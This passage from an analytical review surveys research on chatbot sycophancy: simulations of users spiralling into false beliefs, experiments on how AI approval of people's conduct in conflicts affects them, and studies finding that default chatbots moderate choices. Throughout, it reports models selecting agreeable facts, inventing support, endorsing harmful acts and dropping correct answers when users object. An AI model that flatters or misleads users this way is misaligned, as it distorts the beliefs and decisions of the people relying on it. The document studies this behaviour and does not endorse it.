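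It is harder to tell whether the default model was being sycophantic, because a triple such as 8-10-12 is an obvious one to offer after 2-4-6, and GPT-5.1 might have offered it whatever the participant had guessed. Batista and Griffiths suggest, among other reasons, that the model may treat a stated guess as a request for verification or may favor examples that continue the conversation smoothly. Hiding the guesses from the model and comparing the triples would help show whether it fits its examples to the guess or just offers predictable ones, though the harm to the participant would be the same either way.

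### A simulated user and an agreeable bot

Chandra and colleagues simulate the process by computer over a much longer conversation. The user is unsure whether a claim is true. Each round has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion. The chance of stating a view equals the user's current belief in it, so someone who is 70 percent sure of a claim voices it in 70 percent of rounds.
2. The bot privately looks up two relevant facts.
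3. The bot mentions one of them, or a false version of one.
4. The user applies Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot picked a fact at random and reported it truthfully.

Chandra and colleagues illustrate this with vaccine safety and the day's news headlines. The headache diary works just as well if the two facts are two days without breakfast. They gave each fact a 3/5 chance of pointing to the right answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the wrong one, the same figures as in the diary. The user starts at 50 percent, and each fact that supports the breakfast theory multiplies the odds by 1.5. A fact against it cancels one in favor, so what counts is the net number of confirmations:

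| Net confirmations | Odds | Belief in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 | 92% |
| 12 | 129.7 | 99.2% |

Twelve net confirmations take the user past 99 percent confidence, the point at which Chandra and colleagues count the conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral. They varied how often the bot replied sycophantically rather than impartially, from never to always in steps of 10 percentage points, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting.

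When a bot that could invent facts was sycophantic in every round, half of all users became nearly certain of the false claim. Its replies carried no information about the world, so users were as likely to settle on the false claim as on the true one. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, more users became nearly certain of the false claim than with an impartial bot. A bot that invented facts at random also misled some users, but fewer at every setting, because its inventions did not follow the user's opinion.

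Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate that real models are 50 to 70 percent sycophantic on this scale, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues of how models answer questions. The estimate is uncertain because those tests did not measure how often a model picks the most flattering fact available. Batista and Griffiths, who cite the same work, report that models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7 percent of cases after a user disagreed.

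### A bot that tells only the truth

To test whether stopping chatbots from making things up would solve the problem, Chandra and colleagues simulated a bot that could report only true facts but still picked the more agreeable of two facts. If the breakfast theory is false, each day in the diary has a 40 percent chance of a headache. The chance that neither of two days has one is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent, so in the other 64 percent of rounds the bot has a true fact that supports the theory.

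| Bot | Chance that the reply supports the false theory when the user states it | Chance when the user states the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Truthful, always agreeable | 64% | 16% |
| Free to invent, always agreeable | 100% | 0% |

A user who kept stating the theory to the truthful bot would gain 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 net confirmations per round and pass 99 percent confidence in it after about 43 rounds on average. With the impartial bot, the same user would lose 0.2 net confirmations per round and gradually move towards the truth.

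In the simulation, users state whichever view they currently lean to, which creates a tipping point. If a user believes the false theory with probability *p*, the truthful bot supports it with probability 0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*). When *p* is 50 percent, the bot supports the theory 40 percent of the time, no more often than the impartial bot does. Once *p* passes about 71 percent, more than half of the replies support the theory, and the user tends to become more certain of it. Three net confirmations at the start are enough to pass this threshold, and some users will receive them by chance.

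Chandra and colleagues found that the truthful bot caused fewer spirals than the inventing one, but more than the impartial bot, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. The size of the risk depends on their assumptions. If conversations had no length limit, a truthful bot that was agreeable in every round would lead about 15 percent of users to 99 percent confidence in the false claim, against 0.8 percent for an impartial bot. This fits what Costello and colleagues found in real people, whose belief in conspiracy theories still rose when GPT-4o was told to use only true claims. Most simulated users, though, ended up leaning toward the truth, because the facts supported it overall even after the bot had picked among them.

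### A user who suspects sycophancy

Users who knew that the truthful bot always picked the more agreeable fact might instead protect themselves by allowing for this habit. When the user states the theory, the bot can support it 84 percent of the time if it is true (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) and 64 percent of the time if it is false. A supporting reply should therefore multiply the odds by 0.84 ÷ 0.64 = 1.31 instead of 1.5. A contrary reply is much stronger evidence than it looks, because it means the bot had nothing agreeable to report. It should multiply the odds by 0.16 ÷ 0.36 = 0.44 instead of 0.67.

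These corrections reverse the outcome. Suppose a user states the false theory 100 times and receives 64 supporting replies and 36 contrary ones, all of them true. A user who takes the replies at face value multiplies the odds of the theory by about 85,000, while one who knows how the bot selects its facts divides them by about 130,000.

Real users do not know how sycophantic a chatbot is. Chandra and colleagues therefore simulated a user who knows what a sycophantic reply would look like but has to infer from the conversation how often the bot gives one. Suspicion made spirals much rarer. With the inventing bot, spirals were still more common than the impartial baseline when between 10 and 50 percent of replies were sycophantic. Above that range the rate declined, since the user could recognize constant agreement and discount it. With the truthful bot, the suspicious user's risk also stayed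 above the baseline once at least 20 percent of replies were sycophantic. The truthful bot misled the suspicious user more than the inventing one did, probably because selective use of true facts is harder to detect.

Users who suspect the bot of sycophancy still face some risk, but it is necessarily small. When a reasoner with a correct picture of the possible bots is 99 percent sure of a claim, they are right at least 99 times in 100. So if the claim was equally likely to be true or false at the outset, at most about 1 percent of users facing a false claim can ever become that sure of it, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy they thought possible. The high rates in the simulations all come from users who update their beliefs correctly but are wrong about the bot. Chandra and colleagues point out that small risks still matter at this scale, since 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million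 people.

### Whether people allow for what they do not see

The theory therefore depends heavily on whether real people take selected evidence at face value. Enke (2020) tested this in *What You See Is All There Is* by paying participants to estimate the average of six random numbers between 50 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerized source then showed them every number on the side they had guessed, and numbers from the other side only if it needed them to show at least three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it before starting.

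In one round the visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110, while 50 and 90 stayed hidden. The visible numbers averaged 130. Someone who realized that two low numbers were missing, each 70 on average, would answer 110. The average answer was 119. In a control group that saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, it was 110.

Although the average was middling, 60 percent of participants usually either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them entirely. Reminding participants to think about the numbers they could not see cut the error by about half, which suggests that many had not thought of them at all. Feedback on earlier rounds did not help. The unsuspecting user in the simulations therefore resembles many real people, but by no means all.

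In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) varied how much students knew about the way their evidence was selected. The students guessed whether 10, 40 or 60 percent of the balls in an urn were red, with each equally likely. They saw every red ball that the computer drew but only one in ten of the blue ones. Students who knew this rule guessed 60 percent in 31.3 percent of cases, close to the correct third. Those who knew only that some draws were hidden did so in 53.1 percent of cases, hardly better than the 56.6 percent among those who had no warning. Confidence was about equally high in all three groups and rose from round to round. Students who scored better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to treat the visible balls as representative.

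Warnings that chatbots can be sycophantic resemble the vaguer instruction, because people learn from them that selection happens but not how much or in which replies. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that people then simplify the problem by ignoring the selection. The suspicious user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation knows the bot's method in detail and is unsure of only one number, so the simulation probably overstates how much a warning would help a real person. Enke showed that even knowing the rule is not always enough. His task required more calculation than a choice among three percentages, and in further experiments he found that harder calculations made people more likely to forget the hidden numbers.

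People sometimes take account of why they are being shown particular examples. In a word-learning experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum, which *The Intentional Selection Assumption* reviews, learners generalized differently from the same examples depending on whether the person who provided them knew the word's meaning. This helps only if people guess the reason correctly. Someone who assumes a chatbot is a knowledgeable teacher may reason that a teacher whose rule was "even numbers" would have shown a more varied triple than 8-10-12, and become even surer that the rule is "goes up by two".

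### Starting points, other sources and length

The simulated user starts out 50 percent sure of the false theory, so a few early replies can move the user in either direction. A user who is only 10 percent sure mostly states the opposite view. The truthful but always agreeable bot then supports the theory in 21 percent of rounds, compared with 40 percent for an impartial bot, so sycophancy moves this user towards the truth faster. When the user is 90 percent sure, the agreeable bot supports the theory in 59 percent of rounds, and six more replies for the theory than against it are enough to bring the user past 99 percent. The model therefore predicts the most harm for people who already lean towards the false belief. Chandra and colleagues chose their numbers arbitrarily, and report that starting users closer to the truth lowers the rate of spirals without changing which bots are worse.

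So far, the user has seen no evidence during the conversation except the bot's replies. If a user who keeps stating the false theory also finds one impartial fact elsewhere for every reply from the truthful bot, the gain per round falls from 0.28 net confirmations to 0.08. The user's confidence in the theory then takes about 150 rounds on average to pass 99 percent. With two outside facts per reply, the user drifts towards the truth. Friends, doctors and search engines could provide such facts, though people who look for support for a theory may get a biased selection there too.

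Each round of a simulated conversation also brings new evidence, so one conversation can include 200 separate facts. For most claims, the serious considerations would run out long before that. A chatbot could then only repeat or rephrase them, and a careful user should not count the same point twice. Neither model covers whether people follow this rule over a long conversation.

Most conversations are far shorter than 100 rounds. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how people judge chatbots with different degrees of sycophancy, discussions averaged 3.41 exchanges. At 0.28 net confirmations per round, that is about one confirmation, enough to raise a user's confidence from 50 to 60 percent. With these likelihoods, a user who starts at 50 percent needs at least twelve rounds to reach 99 percent, so brief experiments cannot show whether such spirals occur. Finding out requires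 records of long, real conversations, in which, according to *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), user and chatbot influence each other.

The simulated bot also mentions only one fact per reply. If it had to report both facts it looked up, its bias toward agreeable ones would make no difference, because the user would see both. Real replies are long enough to include several considerations, some of them unwelcome. Conlon and Schwardmann, who cite both theoretical papers as grounds for concern, think this is why ordinary AI advice moderates people.

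## The view that approval is enough

On this view, a chatbot can harden a user's belief just by telling them they are right. Someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly knows far more about the quarrel than the chatbot does, but people who ask this usually have some doubt, and a reply that takes their side relieves it. The reply is also pleasant to read and seems to come from an impartial outsider, so they may leave surer of themselves without having learned anything new. The best evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who measured how often models approve of what users have done and then tested how that approval affects people.

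### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 11,587 messages of three kinds. About 3,000 were requests for personal advice that a columnist or Reddit user had already answered. Another 2,000 came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were. The rest of the messages described potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On average, the models affirmed users' actions about 49 percent more often than people did. They sided with 51 percent of the posters the forum had judged wrong and endorsed 47 percent of the harmful acts.

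The 49 percent is a gap in percentage points. Among replies that took a clear position on the advice requests, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time and the models about 87 percent, more than twice as often. But most replies took no clear position, and the researchers left these out. Including them, based on counts in an earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues, the average model explicitly approved in about 25 percent of replies and people in 12 percent. The models explicitly disapproved in only 3 percent, compared with 19 percent for people, so they differed from people most in how rarely they criticized.

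The choice of human comparison matters too. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objects that highly rated comments and expert answers may not reflect how people actually talk to each other, which is often sycophantic as well. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single comparison fits every role a chatbot plays. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict because many users see AI as a neutral outside opinion. A close friend might well have been as lenient as the models, but their loyalty would have been obvious. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer models.

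### What approval did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four forum dilemmas and read a single reply, which either approved of the poster's behavior or criticized it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to take one side or the other. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had been in the right. They also rated how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologizing, doing something to improve the situation or changing something about themselves.

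| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The figures are the ratings after approval minus the ratings after criticism, in points, with the percentage difference in brackets. Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read an approving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read a critical one.

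The effect in the live chat was about half that in the first experiment. People know their own quarrels well and have often made up their minds about them, whereas someone who has just read a stranger's story may rely on the reply to interpret it. The live chat is therefore the better guide to ordinary use, and its effect of a full point on a seven-point scale is still large for one short conversation.

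Friendliness does not explain the effect. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the voice of a close friend while keeping its content. The friendly versions opened with "Hey there", and the friendly version of a critical reply about a pregnancy announcement ended with a heart. Tone made no significant difference to how right people thought they were. The estimated effect was 0.15 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval ruled out anything above about half a point.

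Participants trusted a reply more, and thought it better, when they believed a person had written it. But approval changed their view of the conflict about as much when they believed it came from an AI, and the difference was not significant.

### Approval as social evidence

Cheng and colleagues suggest that people go to an adviser for an outside view and mistake affirmation for one. A person can't look up whether they were unfair to a sister, so the opinion of someone with no stake in the matter is among the best evidence available. If an impartial stranger hears the story and takes their side, that approval gives them some reason to feel surer, even if no argument comes with it.

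Users who overestimate how selectively a chatbot gives approval will read too much into that approval. Suppose a user is 50 percent sure that they were in the right, and believes the chatbot sides with everyone who is in the right and only one in ten people who are in the wrong. By Bayes' rule, approval should multiply the odds by 10 and make the user 91 percent sure. But the models sided with 51 percent of the posters whom the forum had judged wrong. Even if they also sided with everyone in the right, their approval should multiply the odds by only 1 ÷ 0.51, or about 2, which would make the user 66 percent sure. Rehani and colleagues also list agreeing with whichever side of a conflict the user presents as a form of social sycophancy. A model that does this can approve of both parties to the same quarrel.

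Models often phrase their approval so that it looks impartial. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that they rarely wrote that a user was "right" and tended to use neutral, academic language instead. One user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. In written impressions of the live chat, 7 percent of participants who had talked to the approving model described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8 percent of those who had talked to the critical one.

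In the experiment with human and AI labels, approval also had a stronger effect on people who rated its source as more objective. That fits the idea of social evidence, but the researchers did not assign people to see the source as objective. Some participants may have found the reply convincing for other reasons and therefore rated its source as more objective.

A more direct test is to make the source look less neutral. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with an approving chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered their ratings of the chatbot's objectivity but did not significantly change how right they thought they were. Approval may work more by making people feel understood,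 which the warning left intact, than by affecting how they judge the source.

However, the warning was too weak to settle the matter, because it reduced perceived objectivity by only 0.11 standard deviations. If participants' belief that they were right depended partly on perceived objectivity, that belief should have fallen by less than 0.11, and the estimated fall was 0.08. An experiment of this size can't reliably distinguish such a small effect from no effect, so the result is compatible with either explanation.

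Approval may also harden a belief by giving the user less reason to reconsider it. A doubtful person has to think about the other side after hearing "you may have hurt her" but can stop there after hearing "you did nothing wrong." In the live chats, fewer than 10 percent of the approving model's messages raised the other person's perspective, and the critical model raised it much more often. The social psychologist Anat Perry wrote the commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026) to accompany the study. She argues in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that people learn from disagreement with others, even though it feels bad.

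Some evidence suggests that approval does make people feel finished with a question. In their work on AI and close relationships, Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with either an approving chatbot or a neutral one. Those who talked to the approving one felt more strongly, by 0.26 standard deviations, that they had already discussed the matter enough. If they then don't talk to a friend, they may miss the friend's objections.

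### Whether the experiments isolate approval

The approving replies also gave reasons for the approval. In one of the imagined conflicts, the poster's wife is six weeks pregnant. The poster tells relatives at a Christmas gathering in the home of the poster's brother, whose wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. The sister-in-law finds out and cries for the rest of the day. GPT-4o's approving reply first said that the poster was not in the wrong. It then called sharing such news natural, praised the poster for trying to be considerate, and attributed the sister-in-law's distress to the unpredictability of emotions. It concluded that the poster had been as cautious as the circumstances allowed.

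Only the opening verdict is agreement in the narrow sense. The praise validates the poster but also gives them a kinder account of their own motives, and the remark about emotions explains the distress without blaming them. Both the account and the explanation are elaboration, because the poster can use them to defend what they did. Reinterpreted motives also appear in the tests of ordinary models. One forum poster's group had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o commended the group's intention to clean up after themselves. The reply recasts littering as a failed attempt at tidiness without adding any facts about the park.

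The critical replies also gave reasons. The researchers had GPT-4o write them from the arguments of forum members who had found the poster in the wrong. In the pregnancy case, the critical reply objected that the poster had chosen the sister-in-law's own home and that the announcement was also the wife's to make. The experiments therefore compare favorable and unfavorable verdicts, each with supporting reasons, and no group read a verdict without them.

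The one-point gap in the live chat could also reflect a rise in participants' self-ratings after approval, a fall after criticism or both. The researchers told the critical model to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. They can't separate the two effects because participants rated themselves only after the chat and no group went without one.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. A user who confesses to something and gets only practical suggestions may reasonably infer approval. Comparing approval with a neutral reply could then understate the effect of approval, because both groups would have received some.

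Ibrahim and colleagues compared approving chatbots with neutral ones, after running the neutral replies through the model again to remove leftover affirmation. One of their experiments provides some of the best support for the approval view. The 391 participants rated the approving chatbot 0.39 standard deviations higher for giving them certainty, meaning confidence and clarity about what to do next, but not significantly higher for practical advice or new perspectives. This suggests that a chatbot can make people feel surer without seeming to tell them more. But participants rated the chatbot's support, not how right they thought they had been, and they may not see a flattering account of their motives as a new perspective.

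Their other results are less favorable to the view. In a three-week study, approval did not make people significantly more certain than neutral replies did. In another experiment, 1,099 people considered conflicts after a single conversation with a chatbot. Those who had talked to the approving chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who had talked to a neutral one, and were no less able or willing to take that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues had suggested that approving replies narrow people's attention to themselves, but the comparison with a neutral chatbot makes it more likely that the critical model had widened it.

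Approval alone may still raise confidence, but probably by less than the one to two points in the *Science* experiments. At most, those experiments show that people judge themselves much more favorably after hearing a case for their conduct than after hearing a case against it.

### One's own conduct and claims about the world

Even if approval alone can convince people that they behaved well, it may do little to strengthen a belief about headaches or a hidden conspiracy. Whether someone behaved badly depends partly on what reasonable people would think of it, so the opinion of an apparently reasonable outsider is direct evidence. But a chatbot's approval gives a user no reason to believe that falling blood sugar caused a headache, unless the user thinks the chatbot knows something about blood sugar.

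The chatbot also has less to add about a quarrel than about a factual claim. It has only the user's account of the quarrel and can't supply a document or statistic about what the other person meant. It can offer interpretations, but the user may experience these more as support than as information. For a factual claim, there are often many studies, mechanisms and examples that the user has never heard of, so added facts can do more to persuade. This might explain why Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts affected political attitudes but found no clear effect of validation.

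People also have more at stake in judgments of themselves. In their study of warnings, Ibrahim and colleagues argue that sycophancy is harder to discount than misinformation because it concerns the user's view of themselves rather than something outside them. They cite earlier research in which flattery continued to influence people who recognized it as insincere. Someone who wants to believe they are a decent friend may accept weak evidence for it more readily than equally weak evidence for a claim about breakfast.

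*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* is consistent with approval mattering less outside personal conflicts. In discussions on a range of topics, people's confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, but the rise did not differ significantly between an objective chatbot, a baseline version and two sycophantic ones. The study may have missed a real difference, and it did not compare the same people's judgments of their own conduct.

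The conflicts in the live chat were also unusually open to reinterpretation. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous, fairly minor disputes, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party, so that participants' beliefs could change. People already convinced that they did nothing wrong, or who know that they did, would probably change their minds less.

Many mistaken beliefs fall between the two kinds. For example, "My colleagues are trying to get rid of me" is a factual claim about other people, but it also excuses the user's part in an argument at work. A chatbot that approves of how the user handled the argument may strengthen both the excuse and the factual claim, without offering any evidence about what the colleagues intend.

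## The view that ordinary AI advice moderates people more than it hardens them

A chatbot can side with a user and still mention reasons to doubt the user's belief. If a user asks whether skipping breakfast is causing their headaches, the chatbot may call the theory plausible and explain how low blood sugar could cause a headache, then add that poor sleep can too. Most of this reply supports the user's theory. But if the user already knew about blood sugar and had never considered sleep, the only new information in the reply is a reason to doubt the theory.

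Conlon and Schwardmann think ordinary AI advice moderates people for this reason, even though it flatters them. Few studies of sycophancy compare a default chatbot with no chatbot, but theirs does, and it covers a wide range of decisions.

### Thirty decisions and a stated leaning

In March 2026 the researchers recruited 1,510 American adults, and each person made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. For example, they decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, or how many dull counting jobs to take on at 25 cents each. Some tasks, such as working out a tax bill, had a correct answer. Real money depended on 24 of the 30. The tasks came from earlier work by Enke and colleagues, so the researchers could not pick ones that suited their hypothesis.

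After reading about a task, participants said which of two directions they were leaning in, for example towards sending "a substantial amount" or "little or nothing". They then made their decision without a chat in about a third of their tasks, after talking to a default chatbot in another third, and after talking to a more sycophantic one in the rest. Both chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The default one was instructed to be friendly and keep its replies to about two sentences, and had no instruction to agree or persuade. The more sycophantic one had one extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Each chat lasted between two and a half and four minutes and opened with a prepared message stating the participant's leaning. Most people sent this message unedited.

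To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 considerations that a chatbot might raise across the 30 tasks. In the counting task, for example, the pay is a reason to take on more jobs and the boredom is a reason to take on fewer. Claude Sonnet 4 then read every conversation and marked which considerations the chatbot had raised. It agreed with human raters 79 percent of the time, while the human raters agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The default chatbot was clearly sycophantic by this measure, since on average 62 percent of the considerations it raised favored the participant's leaning.

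### What happened to people's choices

Conlon and Schwardmann define polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. The effect of a chatbot is the change in that gap:

effect on polarization = gap with the chat − gap without the chat

Suppose that without a chat, people who leaned towards sending the stranger a substantial amount send $2.00 on average, and people who leaned towards sending little or nothing send $1.00. After a chat, the first group sends $1.90 and the second $1.10. The gap shrinks from $1.00 to $0.80, so the effect is −$0.20. To compare tasks with different units, the researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation of choices in the no-chat group, which measures how widely people's choices vary. If the standard deviation were $1.00, the effect would be −0.2 standard deviations.

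The default chatbot's actual effect was about this size, at −0.22 standard deviations. Without a chat, people with opposite leanings made choices 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the chat closed roughly a fifth of the gap. Both groups moved towards the middle by about the same amount. The estimates showed moderation in 25 of the 30 tasks, though only ten were significant even by a lenient standard. By the same standard, choices polarized in one task, in which people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. Among 30 tasks, one such result could easily be chance.

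About a third of the headline effect comes from three tasks that offered only two options, such as whether to pay to vote for a policy. People can change such a choice only by switching sides, so even random confusion narrows the gap. When the researchers replaced these three choices with participants' ratings of how likely each option was to be right, the effect shrank to about −0.14, which was still clearly different from zero.

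The more sycophantic chatbot raised the share of favorable considerations to 77 percent, and the moderating effect almost disappeared. Sycophancy therefore influenced people, but even this chatbot did not push their choices further apart than no chat did.

| Outcome, compared with no chat | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between choices | −0.21 | −0.04 (not significant) |
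| Gap between confidence ratings | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.12 |
| Error in tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Certainty about the final choice, tasks with a correct answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the final choice, other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |

All figures are in standard deviations. They adjust for differences between tasks and between people, which is why the first is −0.21 instead of −0.22. People rated how confident they were about which direction the better choice lay in, so a wider gap means they had become surer of their initial leaning.

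Few experts predicted these results. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 economists, psychologists, computer scientists and other experts. Of these, 84.7 percent correctly expected the default chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82.3 percent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would polarize choices. Only six predicted both that it would moderate people and that more sycophancy would weaken the moderation. However, the 110 experts who also made predictions for individual tasks expected a small average effect of +0.08 standard deviations.

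### Why a sycophantic reply can still moderate

Conlon and Schwardmann's main explanation is that people tend to have overlooked the considerations against their own leaning, like the user who had never thought of poor sleep.

One of their sample conversations shows how this can happen. A participant was deciding how much of $3 to put into a fund shared with two strangers, and leaned towards contributing little. The default chatbot agreed that holding back was tempting, but pointed out that everyone would end up with less if all three thought that way. It suggested a moderate contribution, and the participant put in $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning talked to the more sycophantic chatbot. It encouraged them to trust their instincts, and they contributed nothing. The two people may well have differed to begin with, so these examples illustrate the explanation but don't test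 it.

The gain in accuracy is better evidence. In the seven tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the default chatbot. Random confusion could bring two groups' choices closer together, but it would not make them more accurate. Extra time to think can't explain the moderation either, because conversations with the more sycophantic chatbot lasted just as long and had almost no moderating effect.

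Moderation was also weaker in tasks where a larger share of the considerations favored the user. This held even when the researchers looked only at the chatbot's first reply, which responded to a prepared message that participants hadn't influenced. The share of favorable considerations predicted choices best, followed by ratings of how much the chatbot agreed with people, then ratings of flattery. This is only limited support for the view that elaboration matters more than approval, because the researchers didn't vary arguments, agreement and flattery separately.

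The same pattern could reconcile this view with the experiments in which chatbots raised belief. As the favorable share rose from 62 to 77 percent, the effect on choices went from −0.22 to −0.03. At that rate, the effect would reach zero at a favorable share of around 80 percent, and a more one-sided chatbot would harden people. This is only a rough extrapolation from two averages, but the chatbots that Costello and colleagues told to promote conspiracy theories did argue almost entirely for one side, and they raised belief by many points. A default model may moderate people because it is less one-sided.

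Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that users may allow for a chatbot's flattery, much as buyers allow for the optimism of an advertisement. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical paper, models an AI that tilts its advice towards what people would like to believe. In the model, users who expect the tilt can filter out the predictable part, but they still learn less because the advice responds less to the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information. The experiment offers little sign that people discounted the flattery, since participants who listed sycophancy as a drawback of AI moderated their views no more than those who did not. People who used AI at least weekly did moderate more than others, perhaps because they had learned how to read its replies or ask it useful questions.

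### Choices, confidence and convictions

People can make a more moderate choice without holding a weaker belief. After talking to the default chatbot, people's choices moved towards the middle, but they were more certain that their final choice was the right one for them. Someone who planned to send $2.00 and settles on $1.90 has moderated, but may be surer of the new figure than of the old one.

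The researchers take the rise in certainty as a sign that people found the advice informative. That is plausible for the default chatbot, which also reduced errors. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty at least as much, and significantly more in tasks without a correct answer. Its effect on accuracy was smaller, though that difference is uncertain. People can evidently become more certain without learning more, as Batista and Griffiths found when a default model raised participants' confidence in number rules that were mostly wrong.

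The experiment's closest measure of belief strength is people's confidence that the better choice lay in the direction they had first leaned. The default chatbot did not raise this confidence and may have lowered it slightly. The more sycophantic chatbot widened the gap in confidence between opposing groups by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.06 for each group, even though their choices moved no further apart. Measuring only choices would have missed this hardening. The effect was small, and the chatbot had explicit instructions to build confidence, but the conversation lasted only three minutes.

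The leanings were also new and mostly impersonal. Participants had read about the decision moments earlier, and few probably cared much about how many counting jobs they signed up for. Someone who has told their family for years that skipping breakfast causes headaches has more to lose by giving up the idea. They are also more likely to have heard the usual objections, so a reply that mentions one may add nothing. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy could have stronger effects where a person's identity or self-image is at stake.

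The experiment's evidence of moderation is weaker for moral decisions. In tasks such as sharing money with a stranger, the default chatbot's estimated effect was only −0.07 (95 percent confidence interval about −0.21 to +0.07), compared with −0.16 in the other tasks. The difference could be due to chance, so the moral tasks are consistent with the overall result but add little support for it. They also concerned what people should do next, whereas the experiments by Cheng and colleagues concerned whether people had already behaved well. People who have already hurt a friend have a motive to resist a point they had missed, because they can only feel worse about it, while people deciding how much to give can still act on it.

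In the gun-control experiment by Rathje and colleagues, the default GPT-4o did not make participants' views significantly more extreme. This is consistent with the claim that ordinary chatbots don't harden people's views, but it isn't evidence that they moderate them.

The chatbots wrote about 160 words per conversation, a fifth of what GPT-4o wrote in the first of the conspiracy experiments. Longer replies leave room for more considerations on either side. The default chatbot moderated people about as much in their last five tasks as in their first five, but each task was a separate conversation about a separate decision, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when someone discusses one belief for weeks.

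The choice of models is less of a concern. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but about two thirds were less sycophantic than the default chatbot in the experiment. Participants didn't seem to want more flattery either, as they rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the default one. Under the default instructions, GPT-5.2 tended to moderate people more than the older GPT-4o. Under the instruction to build confidence, GPT-4o still moderated people somewhat but GPT-5.2 did not, perhaps because the newer model followed the instruction better.

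### How often models accept false claims

On this view, a chatbot moderates people by telling them things they had missed, which it fails to do if it simply accepts a false claim. In a study at the University of Arizona, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues measured how often models accept repeated false claims. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and sent each one to seven models 50 times in a row within a single conversation. The models affirmed the statement in 0.08 to 12.3 percent of their replies, according to *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026).

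GPT-3.5, the oldest of the seven, had the highest rate. It affirmed three of the 100 statements the first time and 18 by the fiftieth repetition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, affirming statements in four of 5,000 replies. Gemini 1.5 Pro affirmed 3.1 percent, and the others stayed below 1.5 percent. All seven models are now old, and some newer ones do well on similar material. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently rejected eleven common vaccine myths, even when the user posed as a convinced believer. But their replies to the believer were harder to read, which may make a correction less useful to the person who most needs it.

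Low rates like these probably overstate how well models resist users' false beliefs. Most of the Arizona statements altered or inverted widely known facts, and repeating a bare sentence gives a model no new reason to accept it. Models do worse with less familiar claims and subtler pressure. Even in the Arizona study, the more obscure statements produced a disproportionate share of the errors. *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes a Rochester Institute of Technology audit that used questions about popular films and novels. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time when a user subtly prompted them, while Claude resisted best.

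A model can also abandon a correct answer when a user objects. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) discusses a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London, whose researchers challenged 15 models on climate questions the models had answered correctly. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection.

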